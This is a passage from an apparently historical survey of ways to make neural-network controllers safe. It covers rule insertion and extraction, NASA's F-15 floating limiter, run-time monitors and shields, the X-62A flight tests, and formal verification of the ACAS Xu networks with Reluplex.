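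Towell and Shavlik had two partial remedies. They tried a penalty for moving weights away from their starting values, but did not use it in the experiments they reported. In one network they also froze the units that only defined terms, such as a symbol meaning "C or T" in a DNA sequence. Freezing a unit preserves its meaning but also any mistake in its rule, and training was meant to correct rules that were only approximately right.

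KBANN's best-known results come from two problems in molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes, in 106 sequences of 57 letters each, half of which contained one. The rules came from the biological literature and, by themselves, did not classify any of the sequences as promoters. After training, KBANN misclassified 4 of the 106 sequences and an ordinary network trained by backpropagation misclassified 8, according to Vidal's lecture slides, *Combining Inductive and Analytical Learning*. Towell and Shavlik tested each sequence on networks that had not seen it in training. They counted a sequence as an error only if a method got it wrong in most of 11 trials, which makes the totals look better, but they applied the same criterion to the competing methods.

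A difference of four sequences is small. The evidence is stronger for small training sets, where KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's. KBANN needed only about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. A network with KBANN's wiring but random starting weights did worse than KBANN, so the weights taken from the rules contributed to the improvement.

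The second problem was to find splice junctions, the places where a cell cuts surplus DNA out of a gene, in a set of 3,190 examples. The rules alone classified 61 percent of them correctly. KBANN again led the ordinary network by about 20 points when training examples were few, but it was about two points worse with the largest training set. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules for this problem were too sparse, or that they kept the network close to a mediocre solution.

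So written rules can substitute for missing data, which was valuable in the early 1990s and still is where data are scarce. *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* reports that researchers also applied KBANN to protein folding and to the control of a simple chemical plant. They gained a lower average error, but this did not show that the trained network would obey any particular rule on its next input, even a rule they had written into it.

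### Three ways to read a network

Researchers tried to find out what a trained network does by extracting rules from it. They measured success partly by fidelity, which is how often the extracted rules give the same answer as the network, so a high-fidelity rule set also reproduces the network's mistakes.

The most direct method takes one unit at a time and looks for sets of inputs that are enough to switch it on, regardless of the other inputs. Each set becomes a rule. A unit with 20 inputs has more than a million possible sets, so searching them and reading the resulting rules soon become impractical. One early project allowed no more than four conditions in a rule and still extracted over 400 rules for just one of a medical network's 23 outputs.

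KBANN's designers found a shorter notation for the same thing. For example, a unit might have a threshold of 11, three inputs of weight 6 and four inputs of weight 1. One large input plus all four small ones gives only 10, while two large ones give 12, so the small inputs never matter and the unit computes "at least two of these three". The designers' method, M-of-N, groups similar weights, drops groups that make no difference, and writes rules of this form. For the promoter network it produced a handful of rules. They no longer mentioned conformation, a feature the biologists' rules had required, so a biologist could see that the network had learned to disregard it.

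But M-of-N works on networks that began as rules, where each hidden unit starts with a meaning. In most networks, a hidden unit doesn't stand for anything in particular.

Another approach ignores the network's weights and treats it as an oracle, using only its outputs. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996, builds a decision tree by finding the test that best separates the network's "yes" answers from its "no" answers, splitting the examples by that test, and repeating the process on each branch. When a branch runs short of training examples, TREPAN generates new ones that fit the branch and uses the network to classify them. The method works on any neural network or other classifier. But the tree's agreement with the network is established only by sampling, which can easily miss a rare input on which the two disagree.

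Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* proposed a method that proves the rules it extracts. It assigns each unit a validity interval, a range in which the unit's activation must lie, and works out what the ranges in one layer imply for the next. For example, in the unit for "A if B and C and not D", if B and C are at least 0.9 and D is at most 0.1, the smallest possible total is 3.6 + 3.6 − 0.4 − 6 = 0.8, so the output is at least 0.69. The method establishes this for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges without running the network on any of them.

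To check a rule for a whole network, Thrun's program assumes the rule's conclusion is false and narrows the intervals forwards and backwards through the layers, using linear programming, a standard optimisation technique. If some interval becomes empty, no input can satisfy the rule's conditions and violate its conclusion, so the rule is proved. The method is sound in the sense used for ordinary software, meaning that it does not confirm a false rule, but it may fail to confirm a true one because it analyses each layer of weights separately.

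Thrun tested rule extraction on a network that had learned how the joint angles of a robot arm determine the position of its tip. The arm stood on a table, and some combinations of angles would have driven it into the tabletop. One short extracted rule was that a position is safe if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third's is at most 27.3 degrees. This rule covered 17.1 percent of all configurations, and further rules covered less and less.

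| Rules extracted | Share of configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The configurations the rules did not cover were mostly those where the tip was close to the table, where an operator would most want a rule. Thrun's proofs also applied to the network's estimate of the arm's position. Because the network was a fairly accurate but inexact model of the arm, the arm could still scratch the table in a position proved "safe". Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that anyone would find compact and accurate rules for every network.

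### Fidelity against readability

By 1995 there were enough rule-extraction methods to need classifying. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed five criteria that became standard: what kinds of rule a method can express, how much it uses the network's internal structure, whether the network needs special training, how much computing the method takes, and how good the rules are. They divided rule quality into accuracy on new cases, fidelity to the network, consistency across training runs, and comprehensibility, usually measured by counting rules and conditions.

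Extracted rules cannot always have both high fidelity and high comprehensibility. KBANN's translation shows why extraction is hard. It can turn any logical formula made of "and", "or" and "not" into a network, at least if the weights are large enough for the units to act as switches. A fast method for determining whether a network ever outputs "yes" would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary formula can be true. No known algorithm does this quickly in every case. Checking that an extracted rule has no exceptions is just as hard.

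The set of rules extracted from a network may be too long to read, even when it is easy to find. For example, a single unit might switch on when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are on. M-of-N notation expresses this in one line, but expressing it in ordinary if-then rules takes 184,756 of them, one for each choice of ten inputs.

Extraction methods therefore simplify, and where they simplify matters. On the splice-junction problem, M-of-N rules agreed with the network on 93 percent of the training examples, but on only 31 percent of the examples that the network got wrong. This disagreement matters most to a safety reviewer who reads the rules to find the network's errors. The overall figure of 93 percent hides it because the network was usually right.

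Corbett-Clark's first criticism of existing methods was that their explanations were not equivalent to the networks. His own method aimed to give a safe, though possibly partial, description of the network, using rules based on how far a case lies from a typical one. Although he had Rolls-Royce funding, he demonstrated the method on heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer rather than engines.

### NASA's adaptive network on the F-15

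The most serious attempt to use extracted rules for safety came from aviation. NASA, Boeing and two research groups in West Virginia were developing flight controls that could adapt when part of an aircraft failed. They used a modified F-15 fighter with extra control surfaces near the nose and swivelling engine nozzles, which let them imitate failures in flight. One neural network, trained in advance and then fixed, estimated how the aircraft would normally respond to its controls. Another kept learning during flight and corrected those estimates after a failure such as a jammed control surface.

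NASA's engineers knew roughly how to check the fixed network. The NASA guide *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) recommended testing the network on data it had not seen, examining its behaviour between training points, and confirming that nobody had altered the weights while loading them into the aircraft. The guide offered much less for networks that learn in flight, and said that research was under way.

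Darrah, Taylor and Skias reported some of that research in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* (2004). The adaptive network consisted of cells, each with a reference point in the space of flight conditions. It assigned each new condition to the cell with the nearest reference point, and it moved these points and added cells as it learned. Darrah and colleagues extracted one rule per cell by collecting the training inputs assigned to the cell, finding the lowest and highest value of each variable, and joining these ranges with "and".

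They first tested the method on the Iris data, a standard set of measurements from 150 flowers of three species. In each of five rounds, they trained the network on 120 flowers, extracted the rules, and compared the rules' answers with the network's on the remaining 30. The two agreed 82 percent of the time and disagreed on roughly 27 of the 150 flowers. This is a modest result for such an easy problem, and it measures only fidelity, meaning how often the rules matched the network, not how often either named the right species.

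Next they used "flight data", which in fact came from an F-15 simulator at West Virginia University. The data had seven input variables and 26 outputs, divided among five networks. One rule applies when speed is between Mach 0.739 and 0.774, altitude is between 20,271 and 21,234, and the angles of attack and sideslip are in similarly narrow ranges. It gives a range for each output, such as 0.346 to 0.409 for a coefficient relating the aircraft's pitching to its angle of attack.

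The ranges leave a small gap. The rule for the first cell stops at Mach 0.7738, and the rule for the second starts at Mach 0.77404. At Mach 0.7739 neither applies, nor does the third rule that Darrah and colleagues print, but the network would still produce an output because some cell is always nearest. The set of points closest to a cell has sloping sides, while a rule made of ranges describes a box, so the boxes either leave gaps between cells or overlap.

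Darrah and colleagues had not settled how to measure the accuracy of the flight rules, which came from a system that had flown. In the flower example they could count matching answers, but here the outputs were continuous quantities and the rules gave only ranges. They planned to compare the rules' boxes with the true boundaries of the cells. They also considered describing those boundaries exactly but feared, as Thrun had, that the result might be no easier to understand than the network's weights and parameters.

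The rules were still useful for some engineering jobs. Engineers could compare the input ranges in the rules with the permitted ranges in the project's requirements document. This would expose the plausible mistake of starting the network with its first cells at zero. The network could then form cells for conditions outside the aircraft's permitted range, since a fighter in flight never has a speed of zero. Engineers could also check whether the coefficients changed smoothly between neighbouring rules, and could pick out odd regions for further simulation after an imitated failure. Imperfect rules are adequate for these checks because a suspicious rule is a reason to investigate, and nobody has to treat the others as proof of anything.

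Safety certification faced much greater obstacles. The extracted rules described the network at one moment, but the network kept learning. Rules could be extracted repeatedly, but an inspector on the ground cannot read a new set each time a damaged aircraft adapts. Conventional monitors rather than extracted rules protected the F-15 in flight.

### The York safety-critical network

Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly, at the University of York, started from what a certifier would need. Developers on British defence projects had to present a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that the software meets its safety requirements. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), Kurd and Kelly observed that neural networks in safety-related work had mostly been limited to giving advice because nobody had produced a convincing safety case. Much of the existing research improved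 average performance, for instance by combining several different networks, and was presented as a contribution to safety.

Their own proposal set out four things that a developer should argue:

- The network computes the intended function, or a part of it whose hazards people can identify.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that new learning does not spoil what it already does correctly.
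- It tolerates faulty inputs, although they thought some applications might not need this.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs, whatever the input.

Kurd and Kelly did not think oracle methods would be enough for the first of these, because the network remains a black box. They wanted an architecture in which each parameter had a meaning that an analyst could examine. Most neural networks do not meet this requirement, so they designed one to meet it.

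They called it the "safety critical artificial neural network". Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, based it on a network whose contents people can write as fuzzy rules. A fuzzy rule can apply partly. An engine temperature might count as 0.75 "high" and 0.25 "medium", and if the "high" rule recommends a setting of 80 and the "medium" rule a setting of 60, a typical fuzzy system outputs their weighted average:

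0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75.

A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest numbers that go into it. If engineers let learning change each rule's recommendation only between 50 and 90, the output is guaranteed to stay in that range for every input to which at least one rule applies, even after any amount of further learning. This also avoids KBANN's difficulty, because training can't push a rule past its limits, however much that would reduce the error.

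Kurd and Kelly derived their constraints from hazard analysis, in which engineers work through the ways a system might fail and what would follow. They concluded that the design allowed "certified learning and generalisation for high criticality roles". Its safety depends heavily on the hazard analysis, however, because a setting of 85 may be within bounds and still wrong for an engine that is about to stall. Tighter limits for each region of operation would help, but engineers would have to know the safe range in every region beforehand, which leaves less for the network to learn. Kurd and Kelly acknowledged this conflict between safety and performance in their 2003 paper and warned that constraints could take away the adaptability that made networks attractive.

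Their main example was a jet engine. Engines wear, and a controller that adapts to the wear can run them more cheaply. In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) took the design through a development process that alternated between training and safety analysis, and presented results from a simulated engine. Nobody appears to have certified the network or run a real engine with it. The argument about bounded outputs also doesn't require most of the fuzzy logic. Kurd and Kelly had already suggested in 2003 that a developer might meet the last of their criteria with an output monitor, which can limit a network even if nobody can read its rules.

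## Limits and monitors around neural controllers, 1999–2026

A monitor can keep an aircraft safe even when nobody understands the neural network controlling it. The standard design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simpler baseline controller performs less well but has been proved safe. A decision module checks the machine's condition and switches to the baseline controller when necessary. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify only the baseline controller and the decision module in advance.

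The main difficulty, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), is designing the rule for when to switch. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is still in an allowed state, but no driver could stop it in time. It is not in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the baseline controller can avoid a collision for good. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the strongest braking, the car is recoverable when

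v² ≤ 2ad.

At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. A monitor that checks ten times a second has to brake earlier than that, because the network might accelerate until the next check. If the car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, it could travel 2 metres in that time and reach 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs 25.8 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore brake whenever the wall is less than about 27.8 metres away. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this technique as common. It shrinks the recoverable region by the most that the machine's state can change between two checks.

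Engineers prove safety in two steps. They show that the baseline controller, started in any recoverable state, keeps the machine in recoverable states. They also show that the machine will still be recoverable at the next check, whatever the advanced controller does before then. Neither step depends on how the network works, so engineers can retrain or replace it without repeating the proof.

For an aircraft, the recoverable states are usually too complicated to describe with a formula. The monitor can instead repeatedly simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the aircraft's present position and take control when the simulated manoeuvre only just succeeds. This requires accurate predictions, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions get worse as the manoeuvre gets longer. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021)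 replaced the advance proof of the baseline controller with checks during operation. In its case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

### The F-15 and its floating limiter

NASA's modified F-15 shows how hard it is to choose the limit on a neural controller. Researchers had tried to describe the aircraft's adaptive network with extracted rules. The network sent corrections to a research controller, which used a model of the aircraft to turn the pilot's stick movements into positions for the control surfaces. Whenever a monitor disconnected the network, a separate conventional controller took over.

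The network came with a Lyapunov proof. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system, rather like the height of a ball in a bowl. In a simplified version for the F-15, the function would be

V = e² + w²,

where e is the difference between the desired and actual rotation, and w measures how far the network's weights are from their ideal values. If V always falls once it exceeds a certain level, neither e nor w can grow without limit. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, state that such a proof guaranteed bounds on the tracking error and the weights.

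In the same year, however, Burken and Larson (2009), in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, told a conference that the project had tried to use Lyapunov methods for verification and that the attempt "was not conclusive". Probably the theorem held for the learning rule, but the engineers could not establish what they needed about the real aircraft. Jacklin (2006) had already described this problem in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*. Lyapunov theory can show that learning errors are bounded, but the bound could be loose enough to allow 20 g, which would destroy the aircraft. Engineers cannot calculate the bound without the detailed dynamics of the real system.

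The proof also did not cover a broken computer. Four redundant computers ran the conventional controls, but the network ran on a single one. The engineers therefore assumed that its output might go "hard over" at any moment, driving a control surface quickly to one side and holding it there. The pilots wanted any disconnection to disturb the aircraft by no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways, and the engineers wanted to keep the load on the structure below 80 percent of what it was designed to bear.

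The first monitor used fixed limits on quantities such as altitude, speed and acceleration, and it returned the aircraft to conventional control if any was exceeded. In a simulated hard-over in pitch, it disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft was already rotating and reached about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor did nothing, although the engineers judged the motion unacceptable. The limits marked the edge of the allowed states, and by the time the aircraft reached that edge, it was no longer recoverable.

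Larson and colleagues kept this monitor and added a "floating limiter", which checks the network's commands before the aircraft has had time to respond. The limiter places a window around the current command. Within the window, the command can change as fast as the hardware permits. The window also moves to centre itself on the command, but only slowly. Ordinary corrections go back and forth and mostly stay inside, while a runaway command pushes one way until it reaches the edge. The limiter then does the following:

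1. It holds the command at the edge of the window, which can move only at the slow drift rate.
2. It signals the network to stop learning.
3. It starts a counter, and if the command stays at the edge for too long, it disconnects the network and fades back to conventional control over one second.

A fixed outer limit, set at 300 degrees per second squared in pitch, also triggered a disconnection. Before any failure, the window could drift by only 1 degree per second squared each second, and the network could stay at its edge for only a tenth of a second before being disconnected. A runaway command could therefore shift the window by almost nothing.

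The simulated hard-over peaked at about 2.3 g with the floating limiter. In another simulation, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 percent of its design limit without the limiter and stayed well below 80 percent with it. The engineers inserted a runaway command at every half-second of a manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. They tuned the limiter's settings in the simulator to meet the requirements, but nobody proved that those settings would work in every flight condition.

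A window narrow enough to stop a runaway network also stops some legitimate commands. The network needed to make large corrections after a simulated failure, so the engineers let the window move faster then. The limiter still disconnected the network within moments in a few simulations, and pilots had to avoid pulling the stick back faster than the window could move. Burken and Larson report 14 disconnections by the limiter. Bosworth's slides, *F-15 IFCS*, attribute the only safety disconnections observed by then to very aggressive pilot inputs, which suggests that many of the 14 were needless.

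The limiter also could not ensure that the network's corrections helped. When the engineers froze part of the tail, Bosworth found that the network reduced unwanted motion but introduced a tendency to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot and the control system keep overcorrecting for each other. Oscillating commands can stay inside the window without persisting at its edge.

NASA also tried to measure how reliable the network was at each moment. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues calculated a statistical range around the network's output. In simulation, this range widened after a failure and narrowed as the network adapted. It gave engineers useful information about the learning, but a narrow range does not prove that a command is safe. Burken and Larson concluded that the project had verified the system by limiting the size of the network's inputs to the flight controls.

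### Shields computed from a specification

NASA's engineers designed the floating limiter by hand. A shield does a similar job, but a program computes it from a formal specification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed shields for programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Penalties can train such a program to avoid unsafe actions, but it may have to try them first.

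The method needs a specification, such as "the robot never enters the pit", and an abstract model of what the environment might do after each action. It then treats safety as a game. The robot chooses an action, the environment chooses any outcome the model permits, and the robot wins if it never violates the specification.

Suppose a robot moves along four squares in a row. Square 4 is a pit and square 3 is icy. The robot can move left, move right or stay, but on the ice it may slide right whatever it chooses.

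The program begins with squares 1, 2 and 3 as possible safe squares. It removes square 3, because a slide from there could end in the pit. When it checks the others again, moving right from square 2 now leads to an unsafe square, but staying or moving left is fine, so square 2 remains. Another check changes nothing. On squares 1 and 2, the only action the shield has to block is moving right from square 2.

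Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank example shows the same planning with numbers. The tank holds 100 litres and must never fill up. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds, and there may be no outflow. Opening the valve could therefore add 6 litres, so the shield does not allow it when the level is above 93. The game for this small example already had 602 states.

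A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions, or it can check each action the learner chooses and replace the unsafe ones. In the second arrangement, the shield has to stay on after training because the learner may still choose unsafe actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in every task, and usually better, though all the tasks were simulated. In a driving task, the unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one learned faster and never crashed. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield kept a submarine from running out of oxygen without changing the learner's performance. Computing the shields for two grid worlds took two seconds or less.

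But the shield is only guaranteed to work in environments that fit the model, so the robot wins the game if the environment does something the model excludes. If a fault in the water supply raised the flow to 3 litres a second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank would overflow within three seconds.

Faulty perception causes the same trouble. In *Seaquest*, the learner received only images of the screen, but the shield read its inputs directly from the simulator. On a real submarine, the shield would need depth and oxygen gauges and would be no more reliable than they were. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), Marra, Genevès and colleagues make this point about shields in general. They suggest uncertain perception may require probabilistic guarantees, and note that planning further ahead can greatly increase the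 computation required.

### Automatic overrides on fighter aircraft

The best-known success of this kind of monitor involves a human pilot rather than a neural network. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which had been on the jets for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that it recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system has saved a number of lives, according to Air and Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

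This design is unusually well suited to avoiding the ground, because the ground does not move, a map gives its height, and the same short manoeuvre nearly always helps. Pilots and engineers also agree on the specification.

Neural networks flew under a similar arrangement on the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test flight controls. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes 12 flights by AI agents in December 2022. The aircraft's "safety trips", which The Air Current traces to the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force's test pilot school, called the agents "completely unproven robots", but said no flight was riskier than ordinary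 F-16 flying.

The trips let engineers change agents quickly. Edwards AFB reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. In 2023 the agents flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Breaking Defense (2024), citing a DARPA video, reports that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight.

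This is strong evidence that the Air Force could test neural pilots safely, the purpose stated in Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024). It is weaker evidence about aircraft with no one on board, because an experienced pilot was the last fallback. The tests also left out much of real combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face non-cooperative adversaries. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned neural formation flight, assumed daylight, two aircraft, preplanned scenarios and a safety pilot ready to take over.

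A sudden switch to a fallback is disruptive, so engineers have also tried giving it control gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested such a system on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot who deliberately attacked the limits. Their software predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn, and calculates the remaining safety margin h. It then sends the aircraft the command

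(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command, with λ = e^(−βh).

The positive constant β sets how early the fallback takes effect. When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has nearly full control. At the boundary, h is 0, so λ is 1 and the fallback has full control.

The system completed all 14 test points and kept the aircraft within its altitude limits and out of forbidden airspace. But the measured acceleration exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the fallback, and the system intervened rather far above the altitude floor. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by taking more control from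 the pilot, but they chose not to. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety software, though the paper reports these faults openly.

### Assured Autonomy and aviation standards

In 2017 DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a programme to develop assurance for systems that keep learning or contain learned parts. One of its demonstrations added monitors to a network that used camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft. Braking is an easy fallback for an aircraft on the ground, but it is harder to determine when to brake, because the monitor needs a way to locate the runway's centre line that does not fail when the network does.

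Aviation authorities have found it easier to write standards for the monitors than for the networks. In 2006 Jacklin wrote that US certification rules did not yet address adaptive systems. In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a practice for using run-time monitors to bound the behaviour of unmanned aircraft with complex software. It extended the practice to aircraft in general in 2021. The standard gives developers a recognised design, but they still have to show that the monitor and the fallback work.

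Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, began work on a joint standard for machine learning in 2019. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers networks trained before use but not those that learn in operation, like the F-15's. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also treats the two kinds of network separately and recommends starting with low-risk uses. In late 2025 the European agency opened consultation on its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI.

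Hobbs and colleagues cite a civil aviation standard under which an "extremely improbable" failure happens no more than once in a billion flight hours. No test programme could fly a network long enough to show directly that it meets this standard. A monitor lets engineers make the safety argument about a much smaller program, which is why Hobbs and colleagues call it a near-term path to certification. They add that engineers should still have some confidence in the main controller.

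### When there is no safe fallback

Monitors have the best record in real machines of all the ways to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. They require much less of the network than rule insertion or extraction does, because its weights do not need a readable meaning. Their specifications also use quantities such as height, speed and distance, which ordinary instruments measure. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback only has to maintain or recover safety, not do the network's job.

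The record is still narrower than it looks, because the monitor in routine use on the F-16 supervises human pilots, and the neural controllers flew in planned tests with pilots on board. But these systems have worked in real aircraft, and their engineers could measure how far each aircraft exceeded its limits.

Many other properties can't be monitored this way because no simple program can detect a violation. A car's monitor can measure the distance to an object ahead, but it can't enforce "give way to pedestrians who are about to cross" without recognising pedestrians and predicting what they will do. A program that did this well would probably need its own neural network. In medical advice, a monitor can reject a dose above a fixed maximum but can't check whether the diagnosis is right. Fairness in lending depends on the pattern across thousands of decisions, so a monitor that checks one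 application at a time could approve every decision even if the overall pattern is unfair.

In other cases the monitor can detect the danger but has no safe response available. A car can usually stop, although stopping on a motorway or a level crossing may be worse than continuing. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and circling is safe only while it has fuel. A surgical robot that freezes halfway through an operation may leave the patient bleeding. Rule checks on language-model agents have both problems. A rule can block a bank transfer, but it can't reliably recognise misleading advice or take it back after somebody has acted on it.

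When a system depends on a neural network's output and no simpler controller can replace the network, engineers need evidence about the network itself. This was true of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose neural networks became a standard test for methods of mathematically proving how a network behaves.

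## Proofs about trained networks, 2010–2026

To prove something about a neural network, engineers choose a region X of possible inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs, and try to show that

for every x in X, f(x) is in S,

where f is the function the network computes. This is a guarantee in the usual form, with the network as the model and "the input lies in X" as the assumption. For a collision-avoidance network, X could be every situation in which another aircraft is straight ahead and getting closer, and S could be every output that tells the aircraft to turn.

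A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output is outside S. It proves the property by showing that there isn't one. There are far too many inputs to try one at a time.

### Bounds and splits

A network with two hidden units is enough to show the difficulty. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

with x between 0 and 2. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the specification is f(x) ≤ 1.5.

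The method that needs the least computation is to work out a range for each unit, as Thrun did with his validity intervals. The first ReLU is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, so f(x) must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that f(x) ≤ 1.5, because they are calculated as if the two units could vary independently, when both receive the same x. The first unit reaches 2 only when x is 2, where the second unit is 1 and f(x) is therefore 1.

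The verifier can instead split the problem at x = 1, where the second unit switches on. Below 1, the second unit outputs 0, so f(x) = x, which is at most 1. Above 1, f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. So f(x) never exceeds 1, and the property holds. The function is linear on each piece, and linear programming can find the exact maximum of a linear function even with thousands of variables.

But each unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so n of them can produce 2^n cases. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10^90. A verifier can often discard most of the cases (the first unit in the example is never off), but nobody knows a method that always avoids the explosion. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in the same class as the satisfiability problem that limits rule extraction. Their proof builds logical formulas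 out of ReLUs. If A, B and C are each 0 or 1, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C)

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. It therefore computes "A or B or C". A network can add up n clauses of this kind, and its output reaches n only if some choice of inputs makes all of them true, which is the satisfiability problem again.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

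In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella wanted to rule out misbehaviour in safety-related networks, which they thought traditional analysis could hardly do. Their networks used smooth activation functions rather than ReLUs. They replaced each function with a simpler approximation and passed the problem to a general-purpose constraint solver. If the solver found a counterexample that didn't hold for the real network, they made the approximation finer and tried again. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) treats this work as the start of the field, but the method could handle at most 20 hidden units.

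In 2017, Katz and colleagues verified networks with 300 hidden neurons each. The networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the "intruder", comes near. Its developers had first calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot of memory for certified aircraft electronics. They then trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, which together took up 3 megabytes.

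Each network has about 13,000 parameters and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the one with the lowest score is chosen. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height determine which of the 45 networks runs.

Reluplex postpones splitting for as long as it can. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU. Suppose the question is whether the small function f can reach 0.5. Reluplex might start with x at 0 and set the first unit's output to 0.5. The unit's input is still 0, which doesn't match, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5, and x becomes 0.5 too. The second unit's input is now −0.5 and its output is 0, as it should be. All the constraints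 now hold, so x = 0.5 is an answer, found without splitting. Katz and colleagues split on a unit only after five attempts to repair it, and they often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled all the others.

They first compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple questions, allowing four hours for each. Two of the solvers answered none, and the best answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The ten properties they cared about were much harder. Six appear here, with the total running time for the cases that finished.

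| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41; 4 ran out of time | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
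| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The last row shows a real fault. The network disagreed with the table it was meant to imitate, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 failures in the second row occurred because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. People decided on reflection that this was acceptable, so the fault was in the specification rather than the networks. A failed proof is useful in both cases, but someone still has to decide whether to change the network or the specification.

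### Faster verifiers and the yearly contest

Most of the progress since 2017 has come from better bounds. Interval arithmetic fails on f because it forgets about x, but a verifier can keep x in the calculation. The first unit is always on, so it equals x. The graph of the second unit is never below the line α(x − 1), for any slope α between 0 and 1. It follows that

f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 1).

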